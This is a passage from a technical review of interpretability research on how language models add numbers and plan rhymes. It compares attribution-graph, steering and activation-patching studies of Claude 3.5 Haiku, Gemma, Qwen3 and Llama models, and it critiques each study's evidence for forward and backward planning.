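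The accounts mostly seem to describe one computation at two levels. Individual neurons at layer 18 look like heuristics, such as one that fires when the sum is odd, but together they add angles. The neurons that Arora and colleagues found for individual last digits all lie in layers 19 to 31, so Llama may first compute a position on the circle and then convert it into a digit. This is only an inference from two studies that used different model versions and prompts.

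The match is incomplete because some important features in Anthropic's graphs respond to numbers that *begin* with certain digits, such as 9 or 95, and Ameisen and colleagues note that circles can't describe these. The accounts also imply different results from an intervention. If Llama adds by rotation, shifting the period-10 circle by one step should raise the last digit by one in every sum. If it relies on a memorised table, it should be possible to disrupt 6+9 without affecting 7+8, even though both sums end in 5.

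Llama-3.1-8B would be the natural model to test this on, because it has single tokens for numbers, a well-studied set of addition neurons and public transcoders from OpenMOSS. A graph of 36+59 in this model would show whether lookup-table features appear around layer 18. If they do, and their decoder vectors point to ten evenly spaced positions on the period-10 circle, the table would be how the transcoder represents the rotation.

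## Rhyming couplets: feature circuits in Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3

Anthropic found evidence that Claude 3.5 Haiku picks the last word of a rhyming line in advance and writes towards it. Anthropic had expected the model to write word by word and look for a rhyme only at the end of the line. Two later studies traced couplets in small open models. On the couplet that Anthropic used, Gemma-2-2B seems to look for a rhyme only at the end. Qwen3 carries the sound of the rhyme over from the first line but seldom prepares for a particular word.

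### The carrot couplet in Haiku

The prompt asked for a rhyming couplet and supplied the first line, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," followed by a line break. Claude 3.5 Haiku continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit."

Lindsey and colleagues found an important part of Haiku's circuit for "rabbit" on the newline token, before the second line begins. If Haiku had improvised, the graph should have shown features for the rhyme and the topic coming together at the end of that line. Features on "it" activate features for words that rhyme with "eet", "it" or "et". These activate features for two candidates, "rabbit" and "habit", on the newline. The candidate features then support "say rabbit" features at the position just before the last word.

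To test this, the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" and "habit" features and injected a "green" feature found in another poem. They tried this at one token after another, and it affected the last word only at the newline. The "rabbit" and "habit" features are active only there, so suppressing them elsewhere probably couldn't do much, and the failure of the "green" injection at the other positions is more informative.

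A model could choose its rhyme early without that choice affecting the rest of the line. Lindsey and colleagues therefore drew another graph, for the word "like" in the middle of the line. In it, the same "rabbit" features support features that fire before comparisons such as "like a". When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the wording changed to suit "habit". They also had Haiku rewrite the whole line 500 times per intervention, and the line's structure changed to lead up to the new ending.

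The broadest test covered a random sample of 25 poems. The researchers injected either "rabbit" or "green", and Haiku ended the line with the injected word in 70% of cases. One poem began "The silver moon casts its gentle light," and Haiku's own second line ended in "night". With "green" injected, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green", and with "rabbit", it wrote about "the path of a lone white rabbit". Neither word rhymes with "light", so the injection overrode the rhyme, but the rest of the line still fit the injected word. One line counted as a success for "rabbit" ends in "hare", which suggests that the feature represents the animal as well as the word.

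The 70% measures how often Haiku uses a planned word inserted from outside, not how often it plans. The researchers found Haiku's own planned words in only about half the poems they examined. Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, also points out that Anthropic doesn't report its steering strength, so nobody can apply the same intervention to another model.

In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Michael Hanna and Emmanuel Ameisen divide planning into two parts, which helps identify what an open model lacks. In forward planning, the model internally represents a word or concept that comes later than the next token, and this representation causes the model to produce it. In backward planning, the representation also causes the model to write a context that the word fits. For example, on reaching "Texas" in "The capital of Texas is Austin", a model might already represent Austin.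 If that representation causes the model to write "Austin", the model is planning forward. It is planning backward only if the representation also causes it to write "is", which it would probably write anyway. Haiku plans both forward and backward in the carrot couplet.

### The same couplet in Gemma-2-2B

Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) replaced most of the human judgement with a fixed test in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*. They used sparse autoencoders rather than transcoders. The autoencoders were trained on the outputs of Gemma-2-2B's MLP layers and had about 16,000 features per layer.

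Their test has two criteria. The first, future-token encoding, requires a feature to promote a word $w$ that the model will write later. If $d_f$ is the feature's decoder vector and $W_U$ is the matrix that turns the residual stream into logits, then $w$ must be among the $K$ tokens that the feature promotes most:

$$w \in \text{top-}K\left(W_U\, d_f\right)$$

The second criterion, precursor influence, requires the feature to affect the path to that word. The researchers subtract a multiple of the decoder vector from the residual stream $x$ at an earlier position,

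$$x \;\to\; x - \alpha\, d_f$$

and let the model write on from there. The next token has to change, at least one token between it and $w$ has to change, and $w$ has to disappear from the text.

A feature that meets both criteria counts as planning. One that promotes $w$ but has an effect only immediately before $w$ counts as improvisation. The researchers leave a case undecided if $w$ already occurs in the prompt or if the intervention turns the output into nonsense.

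Checking every feature at every layer and position would take millions of tests per prompt, so the pipeline first finds a smaller circuit that largely accounts for the next token. This circuit usually has 20,000 to 30,000 active features across all positions. The pipeline then discards features that don't promote any later word, groups the rest by the word they promote, and steers the features in each group together.

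The instruction-tuned Gemma-2-2B completed the carrot prompt with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." Nainani and colleagues ran the pipeline on the tokens leading up to "habit" and found no circuit that met both criteria. They then inspected the circuit for "habit" by hand. It contained one group of features for sounds such as "t" and "et", and another for compulsion, as in "had to grab" and "must". Features that promote "habit" mattered only at the last position. The researchers' working hypothesis is that Gemma improvised, combining the sound and the theme at the end to produce "habit".

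The line fits this reading, since "crunchy" suits a carrot much better than a habit, as if Gemma were still describing the carrot when it reached the rhyme. When Anthropic suppressed "rabbit" in Haiku, the model wrote "a powerful habit", which leads up to the same word more sensibly.

But this is only one poem, and Haiku doesn't show planned words in every poem either. The first criterion may also exclude relevant features, because it requires a feature's decoder to promote the word directly. Haiku's "rabbit" features on the newline work at least partly through separate "say rabbit" features. When Hanna and Ameisen looked for planned words in other tasks, they also accepted features that fire on texts containing the word, regardless of what those features promote. The pipeline's filter would have rejected a "habit" feature of that kind in Gemma.

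The researchers may also have missed something because they applied the base model's autoencoders to the instruction-tuned model. The result is therefore fairly good evidence that Gemma improvised this line, but weak evidence that it never plans a rhyme.

### Planning when Gemma writes code

Nainani and colleagues did report planning when they used the same pipeline to study Gemma-2-2B writing code. They took 60 short Python problems from the MBPP benchmark, all of which the instruction-tuned model solves. They classified 13 as planning, 11 as improvisation, and the other 36 as neither.

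One planning task is to sort a list of pairs by their second element. Gemma writes `sorted(marks, key=lambda x: x[1])`, where the `1` selects the second element. Features that promote "1" are already active just before Gemma writes the comma after `marks`. Suppressing them makes Gemma close the bracket instead, so the list is sorted by the wrong element. The researchers conclude that the model writes the comma because it will need the "1".

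That conclusion is plausible, but the test doesn't establish it. No "1" can follow once the bracket has closed, so any intervention that removes the comma also removes the "1", even if it targets a feature unrelated to sorting by the second element. The only link between these features and the "1" is that they promote it, which the first criterion already required.

In a second example, a formula for tetrahedral numbers, the main text describes the suppressed features as promoting "2", but the appendix lists the steered token as "1". If the appendix is right, the case would be undecided under the researchers' rule, because the prompt already contains a "1".

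Nainani and colleagues also gave the 24 classified problems to the base version of Gemma-2-2B, which has had no instruction tuning. It solved all 11 improvisation problems but only 7 of the 13 planning problems. The tuned model scored 100% on both because the researchers selected problems it could solve.

The pipeline found planning in the base model too, but sometimes with the wrong target. On the tetrahedral numbers task, the base model had features for the correct "2" and also for a minus sign that belongs to a wrong formula. Suppressing the minus-sign features made it write the correct formula. The base model failed on another problem, arranging digits into the largest possible number, where its planned target was "max" and the tuned model's was "sort". The researchers infer that instruction tuning improves a model's choice of plan but doesn't create the ability to plan. This is tentative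 because there were only 13 tasks, and the planning tasks may simply be harder.

### How well Qwen3 rhymes

Hanna and Ameisen studied couplets on a much larger scale, in five Qwen3 models from 0.6B to 14B parameters. They had Qwen3-32B write 985 first lines on 43 topics, so that the models couldn't complete famous couplets from memory. Each model then wrote a second line, and the researchers checked the last words against a pronunciation dictionary. They counted both full rhymes, which share a vowel and final consonants, and assonant rhymes, which share only the vowel, such as "craze" and "page".

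The second lines for "Two hearts entwined where vows take root," show what improves with size:

| Model | Second line | Sound shared with "root" |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | And where the stars are born, they sing. | None |
| 1.7B | two souls forever bound in love. | None |
| 4B | A love that grows beyond all doubt. | Final consonant |
| 8B | A love that time cannot undo. | Vowel |
| 14B | A love that grows in tender fruit. | Both |

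Over the whole set, the larger Qwen3 models produced a full rhyme more than half the time, and the 14B model reached about 60%. With assonant rhymes included, the 8B model rhymed over 70% of the time and the 14B model about 80%. The behaviour replicates in these models, though not reliably.

### The rhyming circuit in Qwen3-14B

For each model, the researchers took up to 100 couplets that rhymed and traced the rhyming word back through a graph. They used the open per-layer transcoders (PLTs) for Qwen3. They found an interpretable circuit in the larger models and illustrated it with a couplet whose first line ends in "stayed". Qwen3-14B wrote the second line, "Hope flickers where the shadows laid".

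At the end of the first line, some active features mark the end of a line of poetry, and others represent the rhyme sound "-ayed". The model then starts the second line with little sign of a plan. About halfway through, features that mark the approach of a line's end become active. They make the model attend back to the end of the first line, which brings the "-ayed" features into the second line. These features stay active until the model writes "laid", and the end-of-line features then make it stop.

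Qwen3 differs from Haiku in timing. Haiku has candidate words ready before it starts the line, whereas Qwen3 retrieves a sound when the line is nearly over.

A graph with frozen attention can't show why the model attends to the first line, so Hanna and Ameisen tested that step with interventions. They defined end-of-line features as those that mostly fire just before a line break, and near-end features as those that mostly fire two to four tokens before the break.

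| What they changed | Where | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| End-of-line features | Second line, after two tokens | × 5 | The line ends early |
| End-of-line features | After the finished couplet | × −5 | The line runs on |
| End-of-line features | End of first line | × −5 | Under 20% of lines rhyme |
| Near-end features | Second line, after three tokens | × 5 | A rhyme comes over two tokens early |
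| Near-end features | Second line | × −5 | Under 20% of lines rhyme |
| Five attention heads | Second line | Attention moved away from the end of the first line | Rhyming falls, but by less |

The drops in rhyming are for models larger than 0.6B, on couplets that all rhymed before the interventions. The lines remained fluent, so they don't seem to have damaged the models' writing in general. Strengthening the near-end features sometimes made the models rhyme several times in a row, as in "Beneath the gray lay stray".

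The most specific evidence comes from five attention heads. Hanna and Ameisen suppressed the near-end features and picked the five heads whose attention to the end of the first line fell most. When they redirected only those heads' attention away from the end of the line, the rhyme rate was 20 to 30 percentage points higher than when they suppressed the features. These heads therefore carry some of the information about the rhyme, but other heads or routes must carry the rest.

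### Steering towards a different rhyme

The "-ayed" features are the most likely to represent a plan, because they are active before the second line begins and lead to its last word. Hanna and Ameisen tested them by replacing one couplet's rhyme with another's.

They first needed a rule for recognising such features automatically. They looked at the ten tokens that activate a feature most strongly and required all of them to be shorter than five characters, with no token appearing more than five times. At least seven had to start with the same vowel or end with the same consonant. The rule seldom picks a wrong feature but misses many right ones.

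For each couplet, they then went through these steps:

1. Find the rhyme features at the end of the first line and multiply their activations by −3.
2. Pick a random couplet with a different rhyme, take its rhyme features, and set them to 7 times their activations in that couplet.
3. Let the model write a second line while these changes are in place at the end of the first line.
4. Check whether the new line rhymes with the second couplet's sound.

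If $z$ holds the original feature activations and $z'$ the altered ones, the intervention adds

$$\Delta = W_{dec}\,(z' - z)$$

to the output of the MLP. Suppose an old rhyme feature has an activation of 2. Its new value is −6, a change of −8. A feature that was silent here but had an activation of 2 in the other couplet goes from 0 to 14. These are strong interventions, and the researchers found the two multipliers by trial and error.

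In the 8B and 14B models, about 40% of the steered lines took the new rhyme, or up to 60% with assonant rhymes included. Hanna and Ameisen compare the 40% with the 60% of lines that rhyme without steering, and conclude that the larger models plan forward. The comparison is a little generous because they steered only couplets that had already rhymed without steering, so the baseline for those couplets is 100%.

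Still, switching 40% of lines to a rhyme chosen at random is clear causal evidence that these features help determine the ending. It is less clear whether this is "planning". A feature for "-ayed" at the end of a line that ends in "stayed" describes what the model has just read, and could be active even if no second line followed. The definition of forward planning covers this case because it allows a representation of a concept as well as a word, but it would also cover a model that stores a sound and looks it up when choosing a rhyme. Nainani and colleagues require features for a specific later word, so they would probably call the same circuit improvisation.

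### Why the words in between fit no better

Steering changed more than the last word. Hanna and Ameisen counted how many tokens the original and steered lines shared before diverging. As a baseline, they had the models write unsteered lines with random sampling, which also makes lines diverge. Steering changed the wording more than sampling did in the 8B and 14B models, but not in the 0.6B and 1.7B models.

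To test whether the steered line prepared better for the new rhyme than the original line did, the researchers removed the last word from each and had the model supply it again. They ran this test with and without steering towards the new rhyme.

| Words before the gap | With steering: new rhyme | Without steering: original rhyme |
|---|---|---|
| From the original line | About as often as below | Nearly 100% |
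| From the steered line | About as often as above | Nearly 60% |

The model was generally no more likely to produce the new rhyme after the steered line than after the original one, which suggests that it hadn't written the steered line to lead up to that rhyme. Without steering, the model returned to the original rhyme after the steered line in nearly 60% of cases, so the steered wording can't have committed it to the new one.

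The researchers had selected couplets that rhymed, which guarantees a score close to 100% when the model sees its own words again. The drop to nearly 60% therefore does not show that the original words suited the original rhyme better. The researchers conclude that there is no strong backward planning, although the results for the 8B and 14B models slightly favour it.

This may be because a sound guides the rest of the line less than a specific word does. A representation of "rabbit" can influence the words that come before it, for example by leading to a comparison with a hungry animal. But "laid", "made" and "afraid" all satisfy "-ayed" and fit different sentences, so a model that represents only the sound can't prepare for one of them. Qwen3's failure on this test is therefore roughly what one would expect if it chooses the actual word late.

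### "Say X" features

In a minority of Qwen3-14B's couplets, the graph contained features for a particular word before the model wrote it. Hanna and Ameisen call these "say X" features. They often appear with rhymes that need a few words before them. For example, a "say night" feature was active before the model wrote "in the night".

To see whether such features also shape the words before X, the researchers tested them outside poetry. They took short fragments of simple children's stories, multiplied the features by 3, 5 or 7, and let the models continue the text. A program checked whether the continuation contained X, and a Claude model judged whether it was coherent up to that point. For a sample of continuations, the researchers judged by hand whether the model had adapted the wording to X.

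In one story, a girl originally saw a cat and started to follow it. With the "say night" feature strengthened, she "saw a cat in the night". Steering on "dream" often produced "recurring dream" or "American dream". In these cases the model seems to have chosen words that lead up to the target word, though only a word or two ahead.

Larger models adapted the wording more often, but even in Qwen3-14B only about 10% of continuations met all three conditions. Strong steering often forced the word in where it made no sense. The test also strengthens these features in a story, and they may act differently at normal strength in a couplet. Hanna and Ameisen suspect that the features work by promoting common phrases that end in X, but are highly uncertain. This could be an early form of what Haiku does over a whole line, or just a preference for stock phrases.

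### Words, sounds and pieces of spelling

The three models differ in what their features represent, and when:

| | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Gemma-2-2B, instruction-tuned | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the second line | Rhyme sounds and candidate words | No planned word found | Rhyme sounds |
| Near the end of the second line | "Say rabbit" | Sounds, compulsion, then "habit" | Rhyme sounds, occasionally a word such as "night" |
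| Words in between | Adapt to the planned word | No sign of adapting | Change, but don't suit the new rhyme better |
| Evidence | One poem in detail, injections in 25 | One poem | Up to 100 graphs per model |
| Features from | CLT | Sparse autoencoders | PLTs |

Haiku also uses rhyme sounds, and it goes from the sound to particular words before the line begins. Neither study found this second step in the open models.

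Qwen3 represents the "-ayed" rhyme with separate features for the vowel and the final "d", and a feature often responds to several spellings of the same sound. The joint report by Lindsey and colleagues describes something similar for words that rhyme with "bent". Models appear to use features that promote words ending in "-nt", "-en" and even "-es", along with features for "-ent" itself. The report leaves open whether the models combine several rough matches or the transcoder has split one property into several features.

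The choice of transcoder seems to affect whether features represent rhyme endings or individual words. *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (Jacopin, 2026) compares two cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) for Gemma-2-2B by the words their features promote. Features for rhyming words cluster by ending, such as "-out", in the CLT with 426,000 features, while individual words have their own features in the one with 2.5 million. Since the model is the same, a graph that shows only rhyme endings doesn't prove that the model doesn't represent individual words. However, the comparison covers all the features in each transcoder and doesn't examine which ones are active on the newline.

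In Qwen3, the transcoders are unlikely to be the whole explanation. They contain features for single words such as "night", and in simpler tasks, such as choosing between "a" and "an", Hanna and Ameisen found features for the upcoming noun. If Qwen3-14B regularly represented a common rhyming word before starting a line, some of the graphs should have shown it. But error nodes account for more than half the influence in a typical graph of this model, and a less common word could be hidden in them.

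Activation patching avoids this problem because it needs no transcoder. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui used it to test more than ten sizes of Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 models, and found that only Gemma-3-27B relies on information about the rhyme at the line break. However, in *What's the Plan?*, Maar and colleagues (2026) report implicit planning in models with as few as 1 billion parameters.

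## Rhyming couplets: steering and patching the end of the line

Two studies looked for rhyme planning in open models without attribution graphs, and their conclusions seem to conflict. In January 2026, Maar and colleagues reported steering 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They describe implicit planning (planning in a model's activations rather than in its text) as a universal mechanism, present in models with as few as 1 billion parameters. In September 2026, Jacopin reported that the newline, where Haiku's planned words are active, had no detectable influence on the rhyme in small Gemma, Llama and Qwen3 models.

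Both can be right about the models, because in most open models the rhyme depends on the last word of the first line rather than on the newline after it. The remaining dispute is whether a model that attends back to that word is planning.

### Steering from one rhyme to another

The method used by Maar and colleagues needs no transcoder. They take many lines that rhyme with "sick" and many that rhyme with "pain", average the model's activations at the end of each set, and subtract one average from the other. For rhyme families $C_1$ and $C_2$, layer $\ell$ and token position $i$, the steering vector is

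$$s^{(\ell,i)}_{C_1 \to C_2} = m\left(\frac{1}{|P_{C_2}|}\sum_{p \in P_{C_2}} x_i^{(\ell)}(p) \; - \; \frac{1}{|P_{C_1}|}\sum_{p \in P_{C_1}} x_i^{(\ell)}(p)\right)$$

Here $x_i^{(\ell)}(p)$ is the residual stream for line $p$, $P_C$ is the set of training lines for family $C$, and $m$ is 1.5. (The formula printed in the paper omits the division, but the text describes averages.) With $m = 1$, the vector would move the average "sick" line exactly onto the average "pain" line. The researchers found that a somewhat larger $m$ gave more consistent results.

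The researchers used ten rhyme families: -ing, -air, -ip, -oat, -ird, -ee, -ight, -ake, -ow and -it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 105 first lines for each family. The researchers used 85 of these to compute the steering vectors and 20 for testing. They steered between 20 ordered pairs of families and sampled 50 second lines for each test line, which makes 1,000 couplets per pair and model.

They added the vector at one layer and one token, either the last word of the first line or the newline. For each model and pair, they kept the layer and position that worked best. This inflates the results a little, but a vector with no information about the rhyme would rarely produce the intended rhyme family at any layer.

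In one example, Gemma 2 9B followed "The house was built with sturdy, reddish brick" with "And stood for years, enduring every trick". With steering towards "-ain" it preferred to end the line with "sun and rain". The main results by model are:

| Result | Models |
|---|---|
| Steering at the last word changes the rhyme | All 23 |
| Steered lines take the new rhyme much less often than unsteered lines rhyme | Gemma 3 1B and Llama 3.2 3B, base versions |
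| Steering at the newline works nearly as well as at the last word | Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B, base and instruction-tuned |
| Steering at the newline towards one word, "light" or "night" | Changes its probability by at most 20 points in Gemma 2 9B and 50 in Gemma 3 27B |

In the other models, steering produced the new rhyme about as often as unsteered lines rhymed with the first line. Larger models and instruction-tuned models generally rhymed more reliably. The experiments cost $600 to $800 in computing time, according to the project's page on the funding site Manifund.

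### Testing whether the line leads up to its rhyme

A change in the last word is at most evidence of forward planning. To test for backward planning, Maar and colleagues removed the first line of each couplet and the last word of the second, then had the model fill in the missing word. One prompt becomes "And stood for years, enduring every", which no longer includes "brick" from the first line. If the model still tends to produce a word ending in "-ick", the wording of the second line must lead to that rhyme.

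Some rhyme families are common in any text, so the researchers compared each rate with how often the other nine families appeared. Every model scored above this baseline. In steered lines, the model returned to the new rhyme about as often as it had returned to the original rhyme in unsteered lines. Steering therefore changed the earlier words in a way that suited the new ending.

This is good evidence that the words before the rhyme fit it. But a vector made from lines ending in "night" and "light" probably carries some of their meaning as well as their sound, and a line about darkness tends to end in such words whether or not the model has planned a rhyme. The test also doesn't show how far ahead the model prepared. In "Soaring above bathed in a golden light", another steered line from Gemma 2 9B, the word "golden" may be enough to make the model produce "light" again. That would be preparing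 only one word ahead, much less than Haiku did when it built a whole line around a starving rabbit.

The researchers also measured how early steering changes the model's most likely next word, but an early change does not necessarily help the line reach its rhyme.

### Planning an answer to a question

Maar and colleagues ran a similar test on questions, to check that their results weren't specific to poetry. They paired nouns that take "an" with nouns that take "a", such as "eye" and "heart", or "elephant" and "whale". For each noun, they used 13 questions to compute the vector and 5 to test it. For each pair, they also used 7 neutral questions that either noun could answer, such as "What large mammal is endangered?"

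Steering near the end of the question made the target noun more frequent in the answer, although the noun still appeared well short of its normal rate on questions that strongly suggested the other noun. In all 23 models, steering also shifted the choice between "a" and "an" before the noun. The researchers take this shift as evidence of backward planning.

That conclusion may not follow, because the vector may contain the choice of article directly. The vector is the average difference between questions answered "a heart" and questions answered "an eye", so the model could write "a" without deriving it from "heart".

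A smaller experiment on Gemma 3 27B partly answers this. Asked how many keys are left when 4 of 7 are lost, and given the opening "Now there", the model writes "are 3". On such questions, the researchers steered the model towards the answer 1, which requires "is". For the keys question, this produced "is" in 93% of cases and "1" in 58%. Adding "is" to the prompt without steering never produced "1", so the steering vector must encode information about the number as well as the verb.

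The average effect was far smaller, however. Over the test questions whose answer was 3, steering produced "is" 9.4% of the time. If the ten questions count equally, the keys question accounts for nearly all of that. In the opposite direction, steering changed the verb in 52.8% of cases and never changed the number, as one would expect if the vector acted on the verb directly.

### Which models use the newline

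The models that respond to steering at the newline matter most for the comparison with Haiku. As a direct test, Ma and Rui used activation patching on five pairs of first lines that differ in their last word, such as one ending in "fright" and one ending in "fear". They copied the activations at one position, at every layer at once, from the run on the second line of the pair into the run on the first. They then counted how often the couplet rhymed with the line the activations came from. Each figure in the table comes from 100 sampled completions.

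| Model | Last word patched | Newline patched |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 1% | 7% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15% | 2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 42% | 7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 53% | 2% |
| Qwen3-14B | 63% | 7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 37% | 1% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 78% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |
| Llama-3 1B | 59% | 2% |
| Llama-3 3B | 87% | 0% |
| Llama-3 8B | 79% | 0% |
| Llama-3 70B | 75% | 2% |

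The 7% figures for Qwen3 probably come from lines that happened to end in the other rhyme. In Qwen3-0.6B, patching the last word itself produced that rhyme only 1% of the time, so the newline is unlikely to be passing on a rhyme from that word.

These results agree with Maar and colleagues' wherever the two studies overlap. Gemma 2 9B also responds to newline steering, but Ma and Rui didn't test Gemma 2. Ma and Rui also repeated their experiment with mean-difference vectors in the largest model of each family. Steering at the newline produced the new rhyme in 85 to 95% of cases across layers 30 to 40 of Gemma-3-27B, and had no effect beyond noise in Qwen3-32B or Llama-3.1-70B. The choice between a vector and a patch therefore doesn't explain why intervening at the newline works in so few models.

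In Gemma-3-27B, patching the last word is effective only up to about layer 30 of 62. Around that depth, patching the newline becomes effective instead, and patching it at a single layer has the greatest effect, 63%, at layer 33. Five attention heads in layers 28 and 30 carry most of the information from the last word to the newline. When Ma and Rui changed only what these heads received from the last word, 57% of couplets ended in the other rhyme.

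Maar and colleagues traced the next stage in Gemma 2 9B, where two heads in layers 30 and 31 read the end of the first line while the model writes the second. They steered the newline, recorded the two heads' outputs, and inserted them into an unsteered run. In four couplets, this reproduced 59% to 93% of steering's effect on the next word at a point where the steered and unsteered lines diverge. The heads attend to the first line throughout the second, but usually affect word choice only near the end of the second line.

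Neither Gemma model depends only on the newline. The heads in Gemma 2 9B also attend to the last word. Gemma 3 27B still rhymed well when the researchers blocked all attention to either the newline or the last word, and its rhyming collapsed only when they blocked both.

Individual features show the same difference between models. In Gemma 2 9B, a sparse autoencoder feature for words that rhyme with "night" also fires on the newline after the first line of a couplet, but not on the newline after the second, where no further rhyme is due. A similar feature in Llama 3.1 8B fires on the rhyming words but not on the newline.

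### Jacopin's test of the newline result

Jacopin set out to test the Haiku experiment itself, in which Anthropic swapped planned words at one position after another and found an effect only at the newline. He splits the result into three claims:

- The intervention works at one position only.
- That position is the newline before the line, well before the rhyming word.
- Features for the planned word are active there before the model writes the line.

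An effect found only at the position immediately before the rhyme doesn't imply planning, because a feature that promotes "around" there will make the model write "around" whether or not it had planned anything.

Jacopin intervened on CLT features but didn't use graphs to find them. He compared every feature's decoder vector with the model's vocabulary, kept the features that promote recognisable English words, and grouped them by rhyme. The prompts were four-line poems that stop just before the final word. He intervened at one token at a time, setting the features for the poem's own rhyme to $-s$ and one feature for a different rhyme to $+s$. The table gives the best result over all token positions and eight strengths $s$ from 0.5 to 100.

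| Model | CLT features | Rhyme | Best $s$ | Injected word before | Injected word after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 426K | -out | 25 | 0.000005% | 48% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 524K | -ee | 25 | 0.0001% | 85% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 16K per layer | -ation | 25 | 0.00003% | 0.9% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 20K per layer | -teen | 1 | 0.000003% | 0.0005% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 20K per layer | -teen | 5 | 0.00001% | 0.0002% |
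| Qwen3-0.6B | 20K per layer | -ation | 10 | 0.00003% | 0.0002% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 20K per layer | -ation | 2.5 | 0.00002% | 0.00008% |

Only the Gemma and Llama combinations reach probabilities that would often change what the model writes. In six of the seven, the effective position was the last token of the prompt, and in the seventh it was the token before that. In a larger set of 444 combinations of prompt and injected feature, the effect was detectable in 247, always at the last token. Injecting at the newlines had no effect.

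Random features also had their greatest effect at the last token, although their effects were much smaller. The location of the peak effect therefore mostly reflects where any added direction has the shortest route to the output. Jacopin also found that features promoting the coming rhyme were no more common on the newlines than in the middle of a line, though this check used one prompt per combination.

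#### Effect size and the choice of transcoder

The probabilities in the table differ by a factor of about a million, and Jacopin concludes that the size of the effect depends on the transcoder rather than the model. The two Qwen3-0.6B rows for "-ation" support this most directly. Both use the same model and inject the same word, "myself", but its probability reaches 0.9% with one CLT and 0.0002% with the other.

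The wider pattern is weaker evidence because a difference between Gemma and Qwen3 could be due to either the model or the transcoder. The Gemma and Llama CLTs come from Hanna and colleagues, while all the Qwen3 ones come from BlueLightAI.

The choice of feature can matter just as much. In the Qwen3-0.6B CLT with 16K features per layer, the leading feature for the rhyme group raised the target's probability by a factor of 3.5, while the feature closest to the particular word raised it by a factor of 33,860. The best steering strength also ranged from 1 to 25 across transcoders, so the best setting for one model can be a poor one for another.

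#### Composing 8,640 lines

When a prompt stops just before the rhyme, the model has nothing left to plan. Jacopin therefore ran a second experiment, closer to Anthropic's, in which the prompt ends at the newline after the third line and the model writes the whole fourth line. He steered at that newline in four combinations of model and CLT, using 12 prompts in all and running each with three random seeds. In each run, the model wrote 60 lines under each of four conditions: no steering, suppression only, injection only, and both together, for a total of 8,640 lines. The table compares the lines written with both interventions to those written without steering.

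| Model and CLT | Injected word | Lines that open with it | Lines ending in its rhyme, unsteered | Lines ending in its rhyme, steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, 426K | around | 703 of 720 | 21 | 38 |
| Gemma-2-2B, 2.5M | can | 366 of 720 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, 524K | that | 470 of 540 | 0 | 4 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, 16K per layer | myself | 1 of 180 | 0 | 2 |

Gemma produced the injected word immediately, and the rhyme hardly changed. A typical steered line, "Around the beach he soon found out", begins with the injected word and ends in the poem's original rhyme. Even the rise from 21 to 38 is misleading, because some lines repeat "around" at the end or follow it with "found". When Jacopin excluded lines where the injected word appeared before the last word, the count fell from 20 without steering to 4 with it. He made this recount after seeing the data, but his main conclusion doesn't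 depend on it.

The large number of lines makes the result look firmer than it is. In Qwen3 the injected word almost never appeared, so the test provides little evidence about that model. In Gemma with the larger CLT, the injected feature is in layer 25, the model's last. No attention layer follows it, so it can affect later positions only by changing the next word. The Gemma feature for "around" is in layer 22, with three attention layers after it, and the Llama feature is in layer 14, with one after it. By contrast, Maar and colleagues steered the newline in Gemma 2 9B at layer 27, before the layers whose heads read it.

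Another limitation is that Jacopin searched for features by their decoders. A feature whose decoder promotes "around" is a "say around" feature. Haiku has "say rabbit" features too, but they act just before the rhyme, and the "rabbit" features on its newline don't make the next line start with "rabbit". If open models had planning features like those on Haiku's newline, a decoder search could easily miss them. Jacopin explains that graph tools weren't available for these CLTs on consumer hardware, but circuit-tracer now supports CLTs for both Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, so a follow-up could look for features in graphs instead.

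#### Patching the newline

Jacopin ran another test that avoids these problems because it uses no features. He wrote pairs of poems that differ only in the last word of the third line, which sets a different rhyme in each. He then replaced one poem's activations on the newline after that line with the other poem's, at every layer, and had Gemma-2-2B generate the fourth line.

With patching, the new line rhymed with the other poem in 11 of 1,260 cases, compared with 4 without patching, a difference that could easily be chance. The experiment had enough lines to detect a rate of about 1.4%. The model kept its own poem's rhyme in 384 cases with patching and 357 without, so patching didn't disrupt that rhyme either.

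The activations at the two newlines had a cosine similarity as low as 0.925, so the newline does contain some information about the word before it. The patch also made the model open the new line with the other poem's rhyming word slightly more often, in 33 cases compared with 4. Gemma-2-2B seems to store the information at the newline without using it for the rhyme. Ma and Rui found the same in larger models. They could read the coming rhyme from the newline in Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, but patching the newline had almost no effect.

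This is the strongest evidence in Jacopin's paper, but it comes from one model. Llama-3.2-1B rhymed on at most 8% of these prompts, too few for the test to work. The controls also don't include a patch on the last word of the third line, which would have shown whether that word controls the rhyme in these poems, as it does in the other two studies.

#### Corrections to the earlier paper

In April 2026, Jacopin claimed to have replicated Haiku's planning site in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B. He withdrew that claim in a corrected version in July, because the position he had found was the last token of the prompt, not the newline.

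He also corrected an error in his code, which had given the CLT's encoder the residual stream after the MLP layer instead of before it. Three rhyme features in Gemma had therefore appeared active at the last token, with values of 0.98, 0.25 and 0.36. With the correct input, all three were exactly zero. The steering results didn't depend on these readings, but the correction changes how to interpret them, because setting an inactive feature to $-s$ only adds the negative of its direction and suppresses no existing activation. Jacopin's experiments differ in this respect from Anthropic's, which suppressed features that were active in Haiku.

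Jacopin wrote the September preprint alone and revised it after reviewers commented on an earlier version. Maar and colleagues presented their work at ICLR 2026, a peer-reviewed machine-learning conference.

### Jacopin's rerun of the steering experiment

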